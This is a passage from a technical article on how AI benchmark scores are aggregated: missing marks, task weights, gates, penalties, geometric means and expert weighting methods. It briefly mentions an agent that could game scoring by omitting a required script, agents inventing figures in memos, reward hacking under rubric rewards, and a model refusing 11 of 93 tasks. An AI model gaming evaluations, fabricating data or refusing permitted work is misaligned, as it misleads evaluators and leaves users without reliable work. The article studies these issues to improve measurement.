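All of these scores are now out of date. In the main 2025 experiment, the best agent, which ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, compared with 26.6% for o1. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a successor with tasks from several scientific disciplines, reports average partial scores on 93 tasks of 59.1% for GPT-6-Astra and 58.2% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The rise since 2025 isn't a precise measure of progress because the tasks are different, but it is far too large to dismiss.

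The newer benchmark also breaks its scores down by stage, much like the breakdown by leaf type. GPT-6-Astra scored 72.7% on modelling, 69.4% on execution and 52.8% on validation. It exceeded 90% on only 13 of the 93 tasks. An agent can therefore average near 60% while completing few replications, because the average includes partial credit for many unfinished ones.

### When a component is missing

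So far every system has had a score on every component. In practice an expert may never return a mark, a criterion may not apply to the task, or a model may be unable to attempt it. As with criteria that a judge can't assess, the evaluator can count the missing sub-score as zero or leave it out. Leaving it out means renormalising, or dividing by the weights that remain:

S = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with both sums over the available components only.

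Suppose the consultants marked B's memo but not A's. The checks contribute 0.450 to A's total and the judge contributes 0.180, which makes 0.630. The combined weight of these two components is 0.8, so renormalising gives 0.630/0.8, or 0.788.

| Treatment of the expert's mark | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| Both marks available | 0.730 | 0.715 |
| A's mark missing, counted as zero | 0.630 | 0.715 |
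| A's mark missing, A's other weights renormalised | 0.788 | 0.715 |
| Mark left out for both, weights renormalised | 0.788 | 0.719 |

A finishes either 0.085 behind B or 0.073 ahead, depending on the rule for missing marks, which few readers would think to look up. Counting the missing mark as zero amounts to assuming that the consultants would have given A the lowest possible mark, while renormalising amounts to assuming that they would have given it 0.788, the weighted average of its other two scores. They actually gave it 0.50, so both assumptions are well off. If the mark is missing for both systems, the rule changes the totals but not their order, because renormalising divides both by 0.8.

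Whether to score a missing component as zero or renormalise the remaining weights depends on why it is missing. Zero is usually right when the system being evaluated is at fault. PaperBench, for example, fails a submission without the required script on every Execution and Result Match leaf. If it renormalised the weights instead, an agent could raise its score by leaving out the script whenever it expected the results to be wrong.

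A criterion that doesn't apply to the task needs different treatment, since no system could have met it. Of the 129 requirements that Poeltl and colleagues set for financial workbooks, 36 are conditional. One requires a single labelled date that drives every time period in the model, which makes sense only if the model has time periods. Each task ends up with between 105 and 126 criteria. When a criterion doesn't apply, its weight goes to the others in its category, so each of the 12 categories keeps the same weight in every task. Suppose a category with a weight of 0.10 has five criteria worth 0.02 each. If two don't apply, the other three are worth about 0.033 each.

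When the evaluator is at fault, as when a consultant never sent a mark, it is best to get the mark. Otherwise it is safer to compare the systems only on the components both have, though this covers less.

Sometimes the score for a whole task is missing. Fable 5.1 refused 11 of the 93 tasks in *PAPERBENCHX*, and the benchmark's breakdown by research area fills those gaps with scores from a fallback model, Opus 5. The result may be a fair estimate of what a customer gets if the product also switches to Opus 5, but it doesn't measure how Fable 5.1 itself performed.

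In *OmniStepBench*, 71 of the 233 tasks involve images or other non-text input, and eight of the 42 models can't attempt them. The formula for overall accuracy averages only the tasks that apply to each model. The text-only MiMo-V2.5-Pro scores 76.0% on text tasks, slightly below the 77.4% of MiMo-V2.6-Pro. But the newer model also attempts the multimodal tasks, where it scores 67.0%, which lowers its overall average to 74.2%. The formula would therefore rank the text-only model higher, even though the newer model is better on text and can do more. If the missing tasks counted as zero, the text-only model would drop to 52.8%, a figure that is relevant to a buyer who needs both kinds of work but would mislead one who needs only text. The main results table reports separate averages for text and multimodal tasks, which avoids the problem.

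### A second set of weights across tasks

A plain average over tasks counts every task equally, however many points it carries. Dividing the total points earned by the total points available instead weights each task by its points. Suppose A and B then do two more tasks, the first worth 10 points and the second worth 40.

| | First task (10 points) | Second task (40 points) | Equal weight per task | Weight by points |
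|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 points (0.90) | 20 points (0.50) | 0.70 | 29/50 = 0.58 |
| B | 6 points (0.60) | 28 points (0.70) | 0.65 | 34/50 = 0.68 |

With equal weights, A wins by 0.05. Weighting by points changes the two weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.2 and 0.8, and B wins by 0.10. These weights don't appear in either version of the formula, so they are easy to overlook.

The difference can be much larger in a real benchmark. Starace and colleagues average over 20 papers, so each has a weight of 5%. Their rubrics range from 69 to 1,963 leaves. If they instead pooled all the leaves at one point each, the longest rubric would have 23.6% of the weight, the shortest 0.8%, and the five longest together 65%. With equal weight per paper, the average leaf in the shortest rubric counts about 28 times as much as the average leaf in the longest.

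Equal weight per paper seems the better choice here. The longest rubric is long because it has 1,815 Execution leaves, and it would be odd to give a paper more weight because its rubric checks more steps. Weighting by points makes more sense when the points reflect something the user values, such as the hours of work each task would save.

Even with equal weights, the choice of tasks affects the average. OpenAI's December 2025 report on GPT-5.2-Codex lists a ten-paper version of the replication benchmark. In a plain average, halving the number of papers doubles the weight of each remaining paper and gives the others zero weight. Repeated attempts can also change the weights if some tasks have more attempts than others. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) gives each agent eight attempts at each task and averages them into one score per task. It also found that every agent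 did worse on more recent papers, so a benchmark with a larger share of recent papers would give the same agents lower averages.

The number of tasks in each category also acts as a weight. The text tasks in *OmniStepBench* comprise 20 single-step tasks, 87 multi-step tasks and 55 that also require tools. Averaged over all 162, Qwen3.8-Max beats Claude Opus 4.8 by 77.5% to 76.3%. If the three groups counted equally, Claude Opus 4.8 would win by 80.7% to 79.1%, mainly because it scores 98.8% on the single-step tasks and Qwen3.8-Max scores 89.7%. *OmniStepBench* warns against reading its averages as a universal ranking. It also publishes the score for each group, so buyers can replace the task counts with weights that match their own work.

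## Gates, penalties and pass thresholds

Every weighted average lets strength on one component make up for weakness on another, even when buyers choose their own weights. This is usually called compensation. Clients often want it, since a memo with slightly thinner analysis and a much clearer layout may well be the better one. It is a problem when the work is worthless without the weak component.

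Suppose two consulting memos each pass 12 of 15 checks. The agent that wrote the first memo invented several figures that the checks don't cover, but the memo is otherwise excellent. An expert gives it 0 for data integrity and 3 for each of the other four qualities, for 12 points out of 15. The second memo is plain and correct. It gets 3 for data integrity, 3 for execution, 2 for analysis, 2 for focus and 1 for format, for 11 points. If the checks and the expert's marks have equal weight, the memo with invented figures scores higher, 0.80 to 0.77.

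This happens because each quality has a weight of only 0.1, and a component cannot lower a weighted average by more than its weight. A higher weight for data integrity would fix this pair, but keeping every memo with invented figures at or below 0.5 would require giving that one mark half of the total weight.

Work is fairly often good in most respects but unacceptable in one. In *ShellBench*, of the 26,151 attempts that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 (9.9%) failed a safety criterion, such as a ban on recommending a duplicate payment. Some of these failures were less serious, because several safety criteria also count an answer as failing if it never mentions the issue.

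### Gates and caps

A gate multiplies the weighted average by a factor g, which is 1 if the work meets every gate condition and 0 otherwise:

S = g × Σ wᵢxᵢ

The condition has no weight of its own, so nothing can offset it. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, use gates in 14 of their 100 coding tasks, for conditions such as leaving the project's own tests untouched. For essential properties that are less absolute, they use a milder rule called a blocker. If the work fails one, its total can't exceed a cap κ, for example 0.60:

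S = min(Σ wᵢxᵢ, κ)

Across 3,495 runs by seven models, failed blockers lowered 274 scores (7.8%) and failed gates set 80 (2.3%) to zero. The ranking of the models stayed the same. Claude Opus 5.5, the top model, lost the most at 3.7 points, about three quarters of that because of blockers. Both rules tend to lower strong models' scores more, because their work would otherwise have earned more. The runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max that failed a gate would have scored about zero anyway. The rules matter more on single tasks. On a task about cancelling queued jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much weaker model overall, averaged 75.6%.

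A gate can also act on one branch of a rubric. *Interlock* (2026) sorts criteria into groups, and the score of a group is

s = p × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ,

where p is the share of the group's criteria that the work meets, and each m is 1 or 0 for one of the group's essential criteria. If the agent meets three of four criteria but misses an essential one, the group scores 0 instead of 0.75, and the other groups keep their points. *Bank-World* (2026) puts the gate between two graders. In six of its banking tasks, the agent must pass every programmed check before the remaining rubric criteria can earn partial credit.

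Li, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *MoveBench*, let model judges operate the gate. Their benchmark covers sports and health coaching, where bad advice can injure someone. Three judges mark each open-ended answer, and each also votes on whether it crosses a safety "redline", for instance by recommending something harmful. The points earned are

e = (1 − B) × (0.35e₁ + 0.35e₂ + 0.30e₃),

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the points from the three judges, and B is 1 if at least two of them report a redline and 0 otherwise. Suppose an answer can earn 20 points and the judges award 18, 16 and 17. It earns 17 points with one redline vote and none with two. (The rubric records a redline as −10, but the formula never subtracts it.)

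Requiring at least two of three judges to flag an answer as unsafe reduces false alarms. If each judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers, and their mistakes were independent, two or more would wrongly flag the same answer 0.7% of the time. Judges probably share some mistakes, so the real rate would be higher. But if only one judge notices a real danger, that judge's flag has no effect on the score.

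### The consulting benchmark with and without its gate

Asthana and colleagues calculated their total both with and without a gate. Their 70 tasks contain deliberate traps, like the fuel placeholder, and range from finding a few relevant facts in noisy files to following a strict output structure. Three agents each did every task, producing 210 responses. One former consultant graded each response on its checks and on the five qualities (data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution and format). A second expert reviewed the grading and could correct it or send it back, but nobody independently graded the responses a second time.

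The relaxed total gives checks and expert marks equal weight, on a scale from 0 to 100. The strict total is the same, except that it is 0 if any of the five marks is 0.

| | o3-deep-research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks passed | 60.2% | 58.2% | 48.6% |
| Average expert mark (0 to 3) | 1.89 | 1.68 | 1.55 |
| Responses with at least one 0 | 7 of 70 | 21 of 70 | 29 of 70 |
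| Relaxed total | 61.51 | 57.15 | 50.18 |
| Strict total | 61.44 | 52.56 | 38.53 |
| Responses accepted | 15.7% | 12.9% | 12.9% |

Both totals put o3 first, Gemini second and Claude third. The order of the strict totals did not change under the other weights Asthana and colleagues tried. Some passages of their paper give a different order, but its tables support this one. The gate roughly doubles o3's lead over Claude, from 11.3 to 22.9 points.

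The gate hardly affects o3, partly because only seven of its responses had a 0. Those seven also got 0 on all five qualities and passed almost no checks, so their scores were already near 0 without the gate. Claude's 29 gated responses lost an average of about 28 points. Of Claude's 62 zeros, 22 were for data integrity, a fault that an average penalizes too lightly. But a relaxed score of 28 out of 100 is poor, which suggests that the gate mostly caught weak work rather than good memos with one disqualifying fault.

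### Minimum marks

A gate that responds only to a mark of 0 lets through work that is merely poor. An evaluator can instead set a minimum mᵢ for each component and accept the work only if

xᵢ ≥ mᵢ for every component i.

Suppose the client of systems A and B requires a human mark of at least 0.6. B passes with a human mark of 0.70 and keeps its total of 0.715. A has a higher total, 0.730, but fails because its human mark is 0.50. It would fail even with a perfect score on the automated checks.

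The consulting benchmark has an acceptance rule of this kind, separate from the total. A response must pass at least 80% of its checks, average at least 2.5 out of 3 on the expert's marks, and have no mark of 0. Because the marks are whole numbers, an average of 2.5 requires 13 of the 15 points. Under this rule, 11 responses from o3 passed, as did 9 each from Gemini and Claude. No response passed on 45 of the 70 tasks, and there was no task on which all three passed.

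A difference of two responses in 70 is too small to separate the agents, and the statistical tests found no significant difference between any pair. But the gap between o3 and Claude on the strict total is far too large to be explained by chance. Both results make sense if o3 avoids disasters more often but produces excellent work about as rarely as the others. A client who plans to edit the drafts has a good reason to prefer o3, but one who would only use a finished memo has little reason to.

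The ban on zeros adds nothing to the acceptance rule, because a response with one 0 can earn at most 12 points, an average of 2.4, which is already below the minimum. All 57 responses with a 0 also failed another condition. Asthana and colleagues keep the ban as a safeguard against failures that their data doesn't yet contain, but any future response with a 0 would also fail on its average. The rule would, however, accept a memo with a 1 for data integrity if its other four marks were 3s, because the average would be 2.6. None of the 29 accepted responses had these marks.

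### Negative points

Negative points lower the score for a specified fault without ruling out the work. In the Autorubric framework, Rao and Callison-Burch let the author of a rubric give a criterion a negative weight, and the judge reports whether the fault is present. For yes-or-no criteria, the score is

S = Σ vᵢwᵢ / W₊, clipped to between 0 and 1,

where vᵢ is 1 if the work has the feature that criterion i describes and 0 if it doesn't. The numerator includes the negative weights, but the denominator, W₊, is the sum of the positive weights alone. A complete memo with no faults therefore scores exactly 1.

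Suppose the rubric for the shipping memo has 10 positive points and a penalty of −4 for an invented figure. The last column shows what happens if the author replaces the penalty with a 4-point positive criterion, "the memo contains no invented figure".

| Memo | Before clipping | After clipping | With the positive criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, nothing invented | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14/14 = 1.00 |
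| Complete, one invented figure | 0.60 | 0.60 | 10/14 = 0.71 |
| Empty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4/14 = 0.29 |
| 2 positive points, one invented figure | −0.20 | 0.00 | 2/14 = 0.14 |

Clipping gives the empty memo and the last one the same score, although only the last could mislead a client. It also raises averages. Scores of 0.60 and −0.20 on two tasks average 0.20, but the average is 0.30 if the evaluator clips each score first. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, avoids most of this. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that HealthBench lets a single conversation score below zero and clips only the final average. *MA-Bench* does not clip its severity-weighted score at all, because a floor at zero would hide the behaviour that the negative items are meant to detect.

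The choice between a penalty and a positive criterion also affects the score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turned HealthBench's penalties into positive criteria, which changed the denominator from P, the total of the positive points, to P + N, where N is the total size of the penalties. Scores rose because responses now earned points for faults they didn't have. In the table, the same change reduces the deduction for the invented figure in a complete memo from 0.40 to 0.29, and gives an empty file a score of 0.29. *PRBench* (2025) proposes a normalised score that accounts for each task's lowest possible score. Scaling from that lowest score to the highest gives (points + N)/(P + N), which equals the last column of the table however the rubric's author words the criterion. This makes scores easier to compare between rubrics, but an empty file still gets credit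 for having no faults.

When a rubric contains only penalties, Autorubric starts the score at 1 and lowers it in proportion to the penalty weight incurred. This rule can also apply to a rubric that has positive criteria, because the framework by default leaves out any criterion that the judge can't assess. If a damaged file prevented the judge from assessing any of the positive criteria, and the judge found no faults, the file would score 1. An evaluator who uses penalties should probably count unassessable positive criteria as zero.

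Penalties can also distinguish a wrong answer from a missing one. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), several dimensions give 1 for a criterion met, 0.5 for partial success, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. One response met one of seven equal criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored 35.7 out of 100. If the three omissions had been errors, it would have scored 14.3. A model that is unsure of a fact therefore gains on average by guessing only if its chance of being right is above one in three. If errors and omissions both scored 0, it would never lose by guessing.

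A penalty is still part of a sum, so points earned on other criteria can offset it. The complete memo with an invented figure scores 0.60, and if added criteria bring the positive points to 40, the same fault lowers the score by only 0.10.

### Geometric means

A weighted geometric mean multiplies the sub-scores instead of adding them, with the weights as exponents:

G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

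A geometric mean is zero if any sub-score is zero, and a low sub-score lowers it more than it would lower an average. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of four equally weighted components, three at 0.9 and one at zero. Their average is about 0.68, but their geometric mean is 0. The geometric mean has no threshold, so the score falls smoothly as the weak component gets worse.

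*VAHBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) scores agents that produce short video dramas by taking the geometric mean of three aspects of quality: meeting the specification, consistency and plausibility. Three sub-scores of 0.6 give 0.600, while 1, 0.75 and 0.05 give 0.335, although both sets have an arithmetic mean of 0.6. Any value below 0.05 counts as 0.05, so a single zero doesn't reduce the whole score to zero. This floor lets high sub-scores partly compensate for a complete failure, since two perfect aspects and a zero on the third give 0.37.

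Their overall score treats completeness more strictly:

S = 100 × C × Q^(3/4) × P^(1/4)

C is completeness, Q is the geometric mean for quality, and P measures how reliably the agent worked and how honestly it reported the result. Since none of these exceeds 1, an agent with a completeness of 0.4 can't score above 40, however good its footage is.

The geometric mean reverses the order of A and B without any minimum mark, because A's sub-scores are more uneven. If the total is simply the lowest sub-score, high sub-scores can't make up for a low one at all.

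| Rule | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.730 | 0.715 |
| Zero if the human mark is below 0.6 | 0 | 0.715 |
| Cap of 0.60 if the human mark is below 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.715 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.709 | 0.715 |
| Lowest sub-score | 0.500 | 0.700 |

A geometric mean makes the weights harder to interpret. In the weighted average, a small gain on the checks always raises the total 2.5 times as much as the same gain in the human mark. In the geometric mean, that ratio depends on the current scores, and for A it is about 1.4. The geometric mean also needs a meaningful zero, because a zero on any component reduces the total to zero. The lowest mark on the RAND essay scale becomes 0 under one method of rescaling and 0.17 under another, so only the first method would have this effect.

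### Passing only if everything passes

The strictest rule makes every criterion a gate:

Pass = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

A pass rule that requires every criterion to be met becomes harder to satisfy as the number of criteria grows. An agent that has an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion passes a task with nine criteria 63% of the time and a task with fifteen 46% of the time. The pass rate therefore depends partly on how finely the task author divided the requirements.

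In one task from *ShellBench*, the agent must choose a restaurant that suits everyone at a dinner and name the files behind the decision. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 met all nine criteria. Another 331 failed solely because they didn't name the required files. The user had asked for the files, so leaving them out was a fault, but those attempts got the same grade as one that chose a closed restaurant.

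*sudo L7* (2026), a coding benchmark, classifies its criteria by severity. An attempt fails if it misses any "crux" or "critical" criterion, and lesser criteria never block a pass. The author has to decide which faults should fail an attempt, which is a more natural question than what decimal weight each should have.

*FrontierChallenge* (2026) averages three passes by its model judge and sets the pass mark at 99.9 out of 100, because small variations between passes can pull a complete submission just below 100. A complete submission would still fail if one pass wrongly rejected a criterion worth a single point, because its average would be 99.67.

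### The case against gates

At any threshold, a small difference in marks can cause a large change in the result. A's human mark of 0.50 is 15 of 30 points, and the minimum of 0.6 is 18. If failure sets the total to zero, A would get 0 with 17 points and 0.750 with 18. In the plain average, that 18th point adds less than 0.007. One point does not reflect a change in the memo's quality large enough to justify the jump. In the consulting benchmark, 13 responses passed at least 80% of their checks and got at least "adequate" on all five qualities, but failed because their average was below 2.5.

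With a gate or pass threshold, a single mistaken verdict can change a score sharply. If an expert in that benchmark hesitates between 0 and 1 for one quality, the choice changes the relaxed total by 3.3 points out of 100, but it can change the strict total by the response's entire score. Adding gates also adds chances for a mistake. If each of ten gates independently failed 2% of good work, together they would reject 18% of it. Gates are therefore safer when a program can verify the condition, such as whether the agent changed a file it was told to leave alone, or when graders must agree.

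Gates also discard information about partial progress. Vrdoljak and colleagues point out that pass-or-fail scoring would put four of their seven models between 1.0% and 3.8%. With partial credit, the same four score between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is clearly ahead of the other three. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on editing slides, gives credit for partial success on critical items because the alternative it considered, giving a branch no credit unless all its critical items pass, often failed to reward real progress.

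An unimportant criterion can also decide a ranking if it acts as a gate. *ShellBench* rescored the same work without its criteria on naming sources and outdated information. Codex, one of the five software frameworks the models worked through, rose from fourth to first, and OpenClaw fell from first to fourth. The top four had originally scored within 0.2 percentage points of one another, so their original order meant little, but the new order came entirely from changing which criteria could fail a task.

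These objections are strongest when the gated score is the only one published. *Bank-World* reports both the average score with partial credit and the share of attempts that met every requirement. Doing the same for A would mean publishing its total of 0.730 and stating that its human mark fell below the minimum. The client could then reject the memo or pay someone to improve it.

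## How domain experts set the weights

When no gate decides between A and B, A's lead of 0.015 depends on three weights that domain experts supplied. An expert who gives the checks 0.5 and the human mark 0.2 may be expressing a general view that correct figures are more important than a consultant's opinion of the memo. But those weights also mean that a gain of 0.10 on the checks makes up for a loss of 0.25 in the human mark, and an expert who holds the general view could easily reject that trade-off.

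### Importance and rates of exchange

People who build composite indicators, such as the indices that rank countries, usually ask experts how important each component is. *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) cites OECD guidance that more significant components should get greater weight, then proves that the weights in a weighted average can't measure importance.

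Take two pieces of work with the same total that differ only on components j and r. One is a single unit lower on j and s units higher on r. The gain has to cancel the loss, so

wᵣ × s = wⱼ, and therefore s = wⱼ / wᵣ.

The weight of j divided by the weight of r is the number of units of r that make up for losing one unit of j. This is true at every level of the scores, whatever question the experts thought they were answering.

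The rate at which a weighted score trades one measure for another depends on their units, but the importance of each measure doesn't. In Munda and Nardo's example, a sustainability index combines the percentage of protected species with national income. Its makers accept a loss of one percentage point of species in return for €100 million of income, which is €100 per person in a country of one million people. If they switch the index to income per person, the ratio of the species weight to the income weight has to fall from 100,000,000 to 100, even though their priorities haven't changed.

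Rescaling doesn't remove the problem. If the makers divide each country's income by the highest country's, €100 million is 0.1% of the highest national income in the example, but €100 is 0.31% of the highest income per person. The weight of species relative to income then has to be about three times as large when they use income per person.

Munda and Nardo see two consistent ways to proceed. An evaluator who wants to keep the average can ask the expert directly for rates of exchange between components, which is called the trade-off method. For example, the expert compares a memo that has 0.90 on the checks and a human mark of 0.50 with a memo that has 0.70 on the checks, and says what human mark would make the second memo as good as the first. If the expert answers 0.90, then 0.20 on the checks is worth 0.40 in the human mark, so the checks need twice the weight. With n components, n − 1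 such answers and the rule that the weights sum to 1 determine every weight.

An evaluator who wants the weights to express importance cannot use a weighted average. One alternative is to compare the systems in pairs and add up the weights of the components on which each is ahead. If system A is ahead on the automated checks (weight 0.5) and system B is ahead on the model judge's score (0.3) and the human mark (0.2), they tie at 0.5 each. They would tie even if A led by only 0.01 on the checks, because this method ignores the size of each lead.

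The proof is sound, but how much the problem matters in practice depends on the scales. If each sub-score has fixed ends and the expert knows what work at 0 and at 1 looks like, their answer about importance may be close to the rate at which they would trade one sub-score for another. If nobody has explained the scale to them, their answer will match the right rate only by luck.

### The question each method puts to the expert

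Most methods of setting weights come from decision analysis and work on country indices. *Tools for Composite Indicators Building* (Nardo, Saisana and colleagues, 2005) and *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) describe several of them.

| Method | Question to the expert |
|---|---|
| Points per criterion | How important is this criterion, from 1 to 10? |
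| Importance classes | Is this criterion essential, important or optional? |
| Sharing out 100 tokens | How would you divide 100 tokens among these criteria? |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of these two is more important, and by how much? |
| Swing weighting | If everything were at its worst level, what would you raise to its best level first, and how much would the other improvements be worth by comparison? |
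| Trade-off method | What score would make these two pieces of work equally good? |

Giving points to one criterion at a time is quick enough for a long rubric. But it doesn't force the expert to choose between criteria, and if the expert gives every criterion 8, 9 or 10, the weights will barely differ.

Importance classes are quicker still, but someone has to turn the classes into numbers. That choice can change which response scores higher, even when the expert's answers stay the same. Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion, one important one and two optional ones. One response meets only the essential criterion, and another meets the other three. If the classes are worth 3, 2 and 1, the second response scores higher, 0.57 to 0.43. If they are worth 10, 5 and 1, the first scores higher, 0.59 to 0.41.

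Sharing out tokens forces experts to choose, because every token they give one criterion is one fewer for the others. Nardo and colleagues warn that experts are likely to become inconsistent with more than ten items. Experts may also reward urgency instead of importance, for example by giving more tokens to ozone emissions because they think governments have neglected them. A consultant who has just read a dozen memos with invented figures might likewise give more tokens to data integrity.

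The method can work well on familiar subjects. In a 1991 exercise that Nardo and colleagues describe, 400 German experts divided points among indicators of an air pollution problem. Their answers were very consistent, although the experts came from both industry and the environmental sector.

### Pairwise comparison

Thomas Saaty proposed the best-known form of pairwise comparison, the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in the 1970s. The expert compares every pair of criteria on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose an expert considers the checks twice as important as the judge's score, the judge's score twice as important as the human mark, and the checks three times as important as the human mark. Each row of the table compares one component with all three.

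| | Checks | Judge | Human mark | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.817 | 0.540 |
| Judge | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.297 |
| Human mark | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.550 | 0.163 |

The weights w are the principal eigenvector of the matrix M, which means that multiplying them by M only stretches them by a constant λ:

Mw = λw

A shortcut for calculating the weights of three criteria is to multiply the numbers in each row, take the cube root of each product, and divide each root by the sum of the three roots. With these weights, A scores 0.746 and B scores 0.715.

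The expert's answers don't quite fit together, since twice as important and twice as important again should make four times, not three. The constant λ measures the misfit. In a perfectly consistent matrix it equals the number of criteria, n, and here it is 3.009. Saaty's consistency ratio compares the excess with the average for matrices filled in at random:

consistency ratio = [(λ − n) / (n − 1)] / random index

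For three criteria, Saaty's random index is 0.58, so the consistency ratio is (0.009/2)/0.58, or about 0.008. By the usual rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.1 is acceptable, though Nardo and colleagues note that people often cite 0.2.

Suppose the expert instead calls the checks and the human mark equally important, and keeps the other two answers the same. The weights become 0.413, 0.327 and 0.260, and B scores higher, 0.716 to 0.698. The consistency ratio rises to 0.19, which is above the stricter limit but within the looser one. The evaluator should ask the expert to reconsider, because one of the three answers is probably wrong and the ranking depends on which one.

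A low ratio shows only that the expert's answers agree with one another. Nardo and colleagues insist that the resulting weights are trade-offs, not measures of importance. The average does use them as trade-offs, but the expert answered a question about importance, so even perfectly consistent answers can produce the wrong trade-offs.

The weights also depend on how words are converted into numbers. On Saaty's scale, "slightly more important" counts as 3, so with two criteria the favoured one gets a weight of 0.75. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also used a "balanced" scale, on which the same words count as 1.5 and give a weight of 0.60.

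The number of comparisons grows quickly, because n criteria form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks, has an average of 17 criteria per rubric. Comparing every pair would take 136 comparisons for a typical task and about 183,000 for the whole benchmark. Pairwise comparison is more practical for a few components, or for the branches of a tree.

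### Swing weighting and the range of a component

In swing weighting, an expert compares the value of raising each component from the bottom of its range to the top. The expert imagines a memo that scores 0 on the checks, the judge's score and the human mark, then picks the component to raise to 1 first. That improvement gets 100 points, and the expert rates the others against it. Suppose the checks get 100, the judge's score 60 and the human mark 40. Dividing each by the sum of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

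These weights are right only for scales that run from 0 to 1. The min-max scaling that put B ahead of A, 0.800 to 0.740, reduced a full swing on the checks to the rise from C's 0.40 to A's 0.90, which is half as large as before. If every step on a scale is worth the same, the expert should give that swing half as many points as before.

| Component | Lowest and highest score | Points for a rise from 0 to 1 | Points for the observed range | New weight |
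|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | 0.40 to 0.90 | 100 | 50 | 0.588 |
| Model judge | 0.50 to 0.75 | 60 | 15 | 0.176 |
| Human expert | 0.20 to 0.70 | 40 | 20 | 0.235 |

With the new weights, A leads again, 0.800 to 0.765. B won under min-max scaling only because the evaluator changed the scales and kept the old weights. The judge's weight should have fallen the most, from 0.3 to 0.176, because the three systems differed least in their judge scores.

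### Do people adjust for the range?

In experiments for *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber varied the range of outcomes and found that people adjusted their weights too little. The bias was larger when people gave ratios of importance directly than when the researchers inferred the weights by regression.

Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments on three weighting methods. Monat's *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (2009) lists the results of these and other studies as values of an index that is 0 when people ignore the range and 1 when they adjust for it fully.

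| Study and method | Range sensitivity index |
|---|---|
| Von Nitzsch and Weber, both methods | 0.17 to 0.75, mean 0.34 |
| Fischer, direct importance weights | 0.12 |
| Fischer, swing weights | 0.62 |
| Fischer, trade-off method | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Asking about importance therefore did much worse than asking about swings or trade-offs, but no method produced a full adjustment. An older study by Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggests a reason. They asked students to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants, and the weights hardly changed when the attributes' ranges did. The students seemed to have plausible ranges of their own in mind and to keep using them when the list of options changed.

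Monat shows how much damage this can do. A car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Min-max scaling stretches the $200 difference across the full 0 to 10 scale, so the cheapest car beats the most expensive by 7.0 to 3.0, although the most expensive is the best on everything else. Full adjustment cuts the weight of price to 0.179, and the most expensive car wins by 8.2 to 1.8. But an adjustment with an index of 0.62, the level swing weighting achieved in Fischer's experiments, only cuts the weight to 0.507, and the cheapest car still wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

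Monat built this example to make the method fail, and accepts that incomplete adjustment often does no harm. He proposes letting people keep their importance weights and fixing the ends of each scale at values the decision-maker considers very bad and very good. For televisions, these might be $6,000 and $4,000, whatever the models in the shop cost. Von Nitzsch and Weber's results cast some doubt on this, because weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than the others. Even so, when the ends are fixed, a new system that extends the range doesn't change the proper weights or the totals. Using fixed ends and asking about swings between them would be better still.

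### Splitting a criterion and changing the method

The way an evaluator lists the criteria also affects their weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight objectives described in more or less detail. An objective tended to get more total weight when the researchers split it into parts. The participants could have compensated by giving each part less weight, but they didn't do so fully. In a rubric that counts every item equally, by contrast, splitting a requirement automatically increases its total weight.

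Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, conjecture that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. Suppose an expert would, on reflection, give the human mark a weight of 0.2, but moves only halfway there from an equal split. With three components, the mark's weight starts at 0.333 and ends at 0.267. If the evaluator splits the mark into usefulness and clarity, each worth 0.1 on reflection, these two of the now four components each start at 0.25 and end at 0.175, for a combined weight of 0.35.

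An expert who weights a tree one level at a time would first give the human mark a weight of 0.267 and then divide it between usefulness and clarity, so the split would not change the total. But weighting by levels may cause another bias. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) cites earlier experiments which suggest that a criterion gets more weight when it appears higher in the tree.

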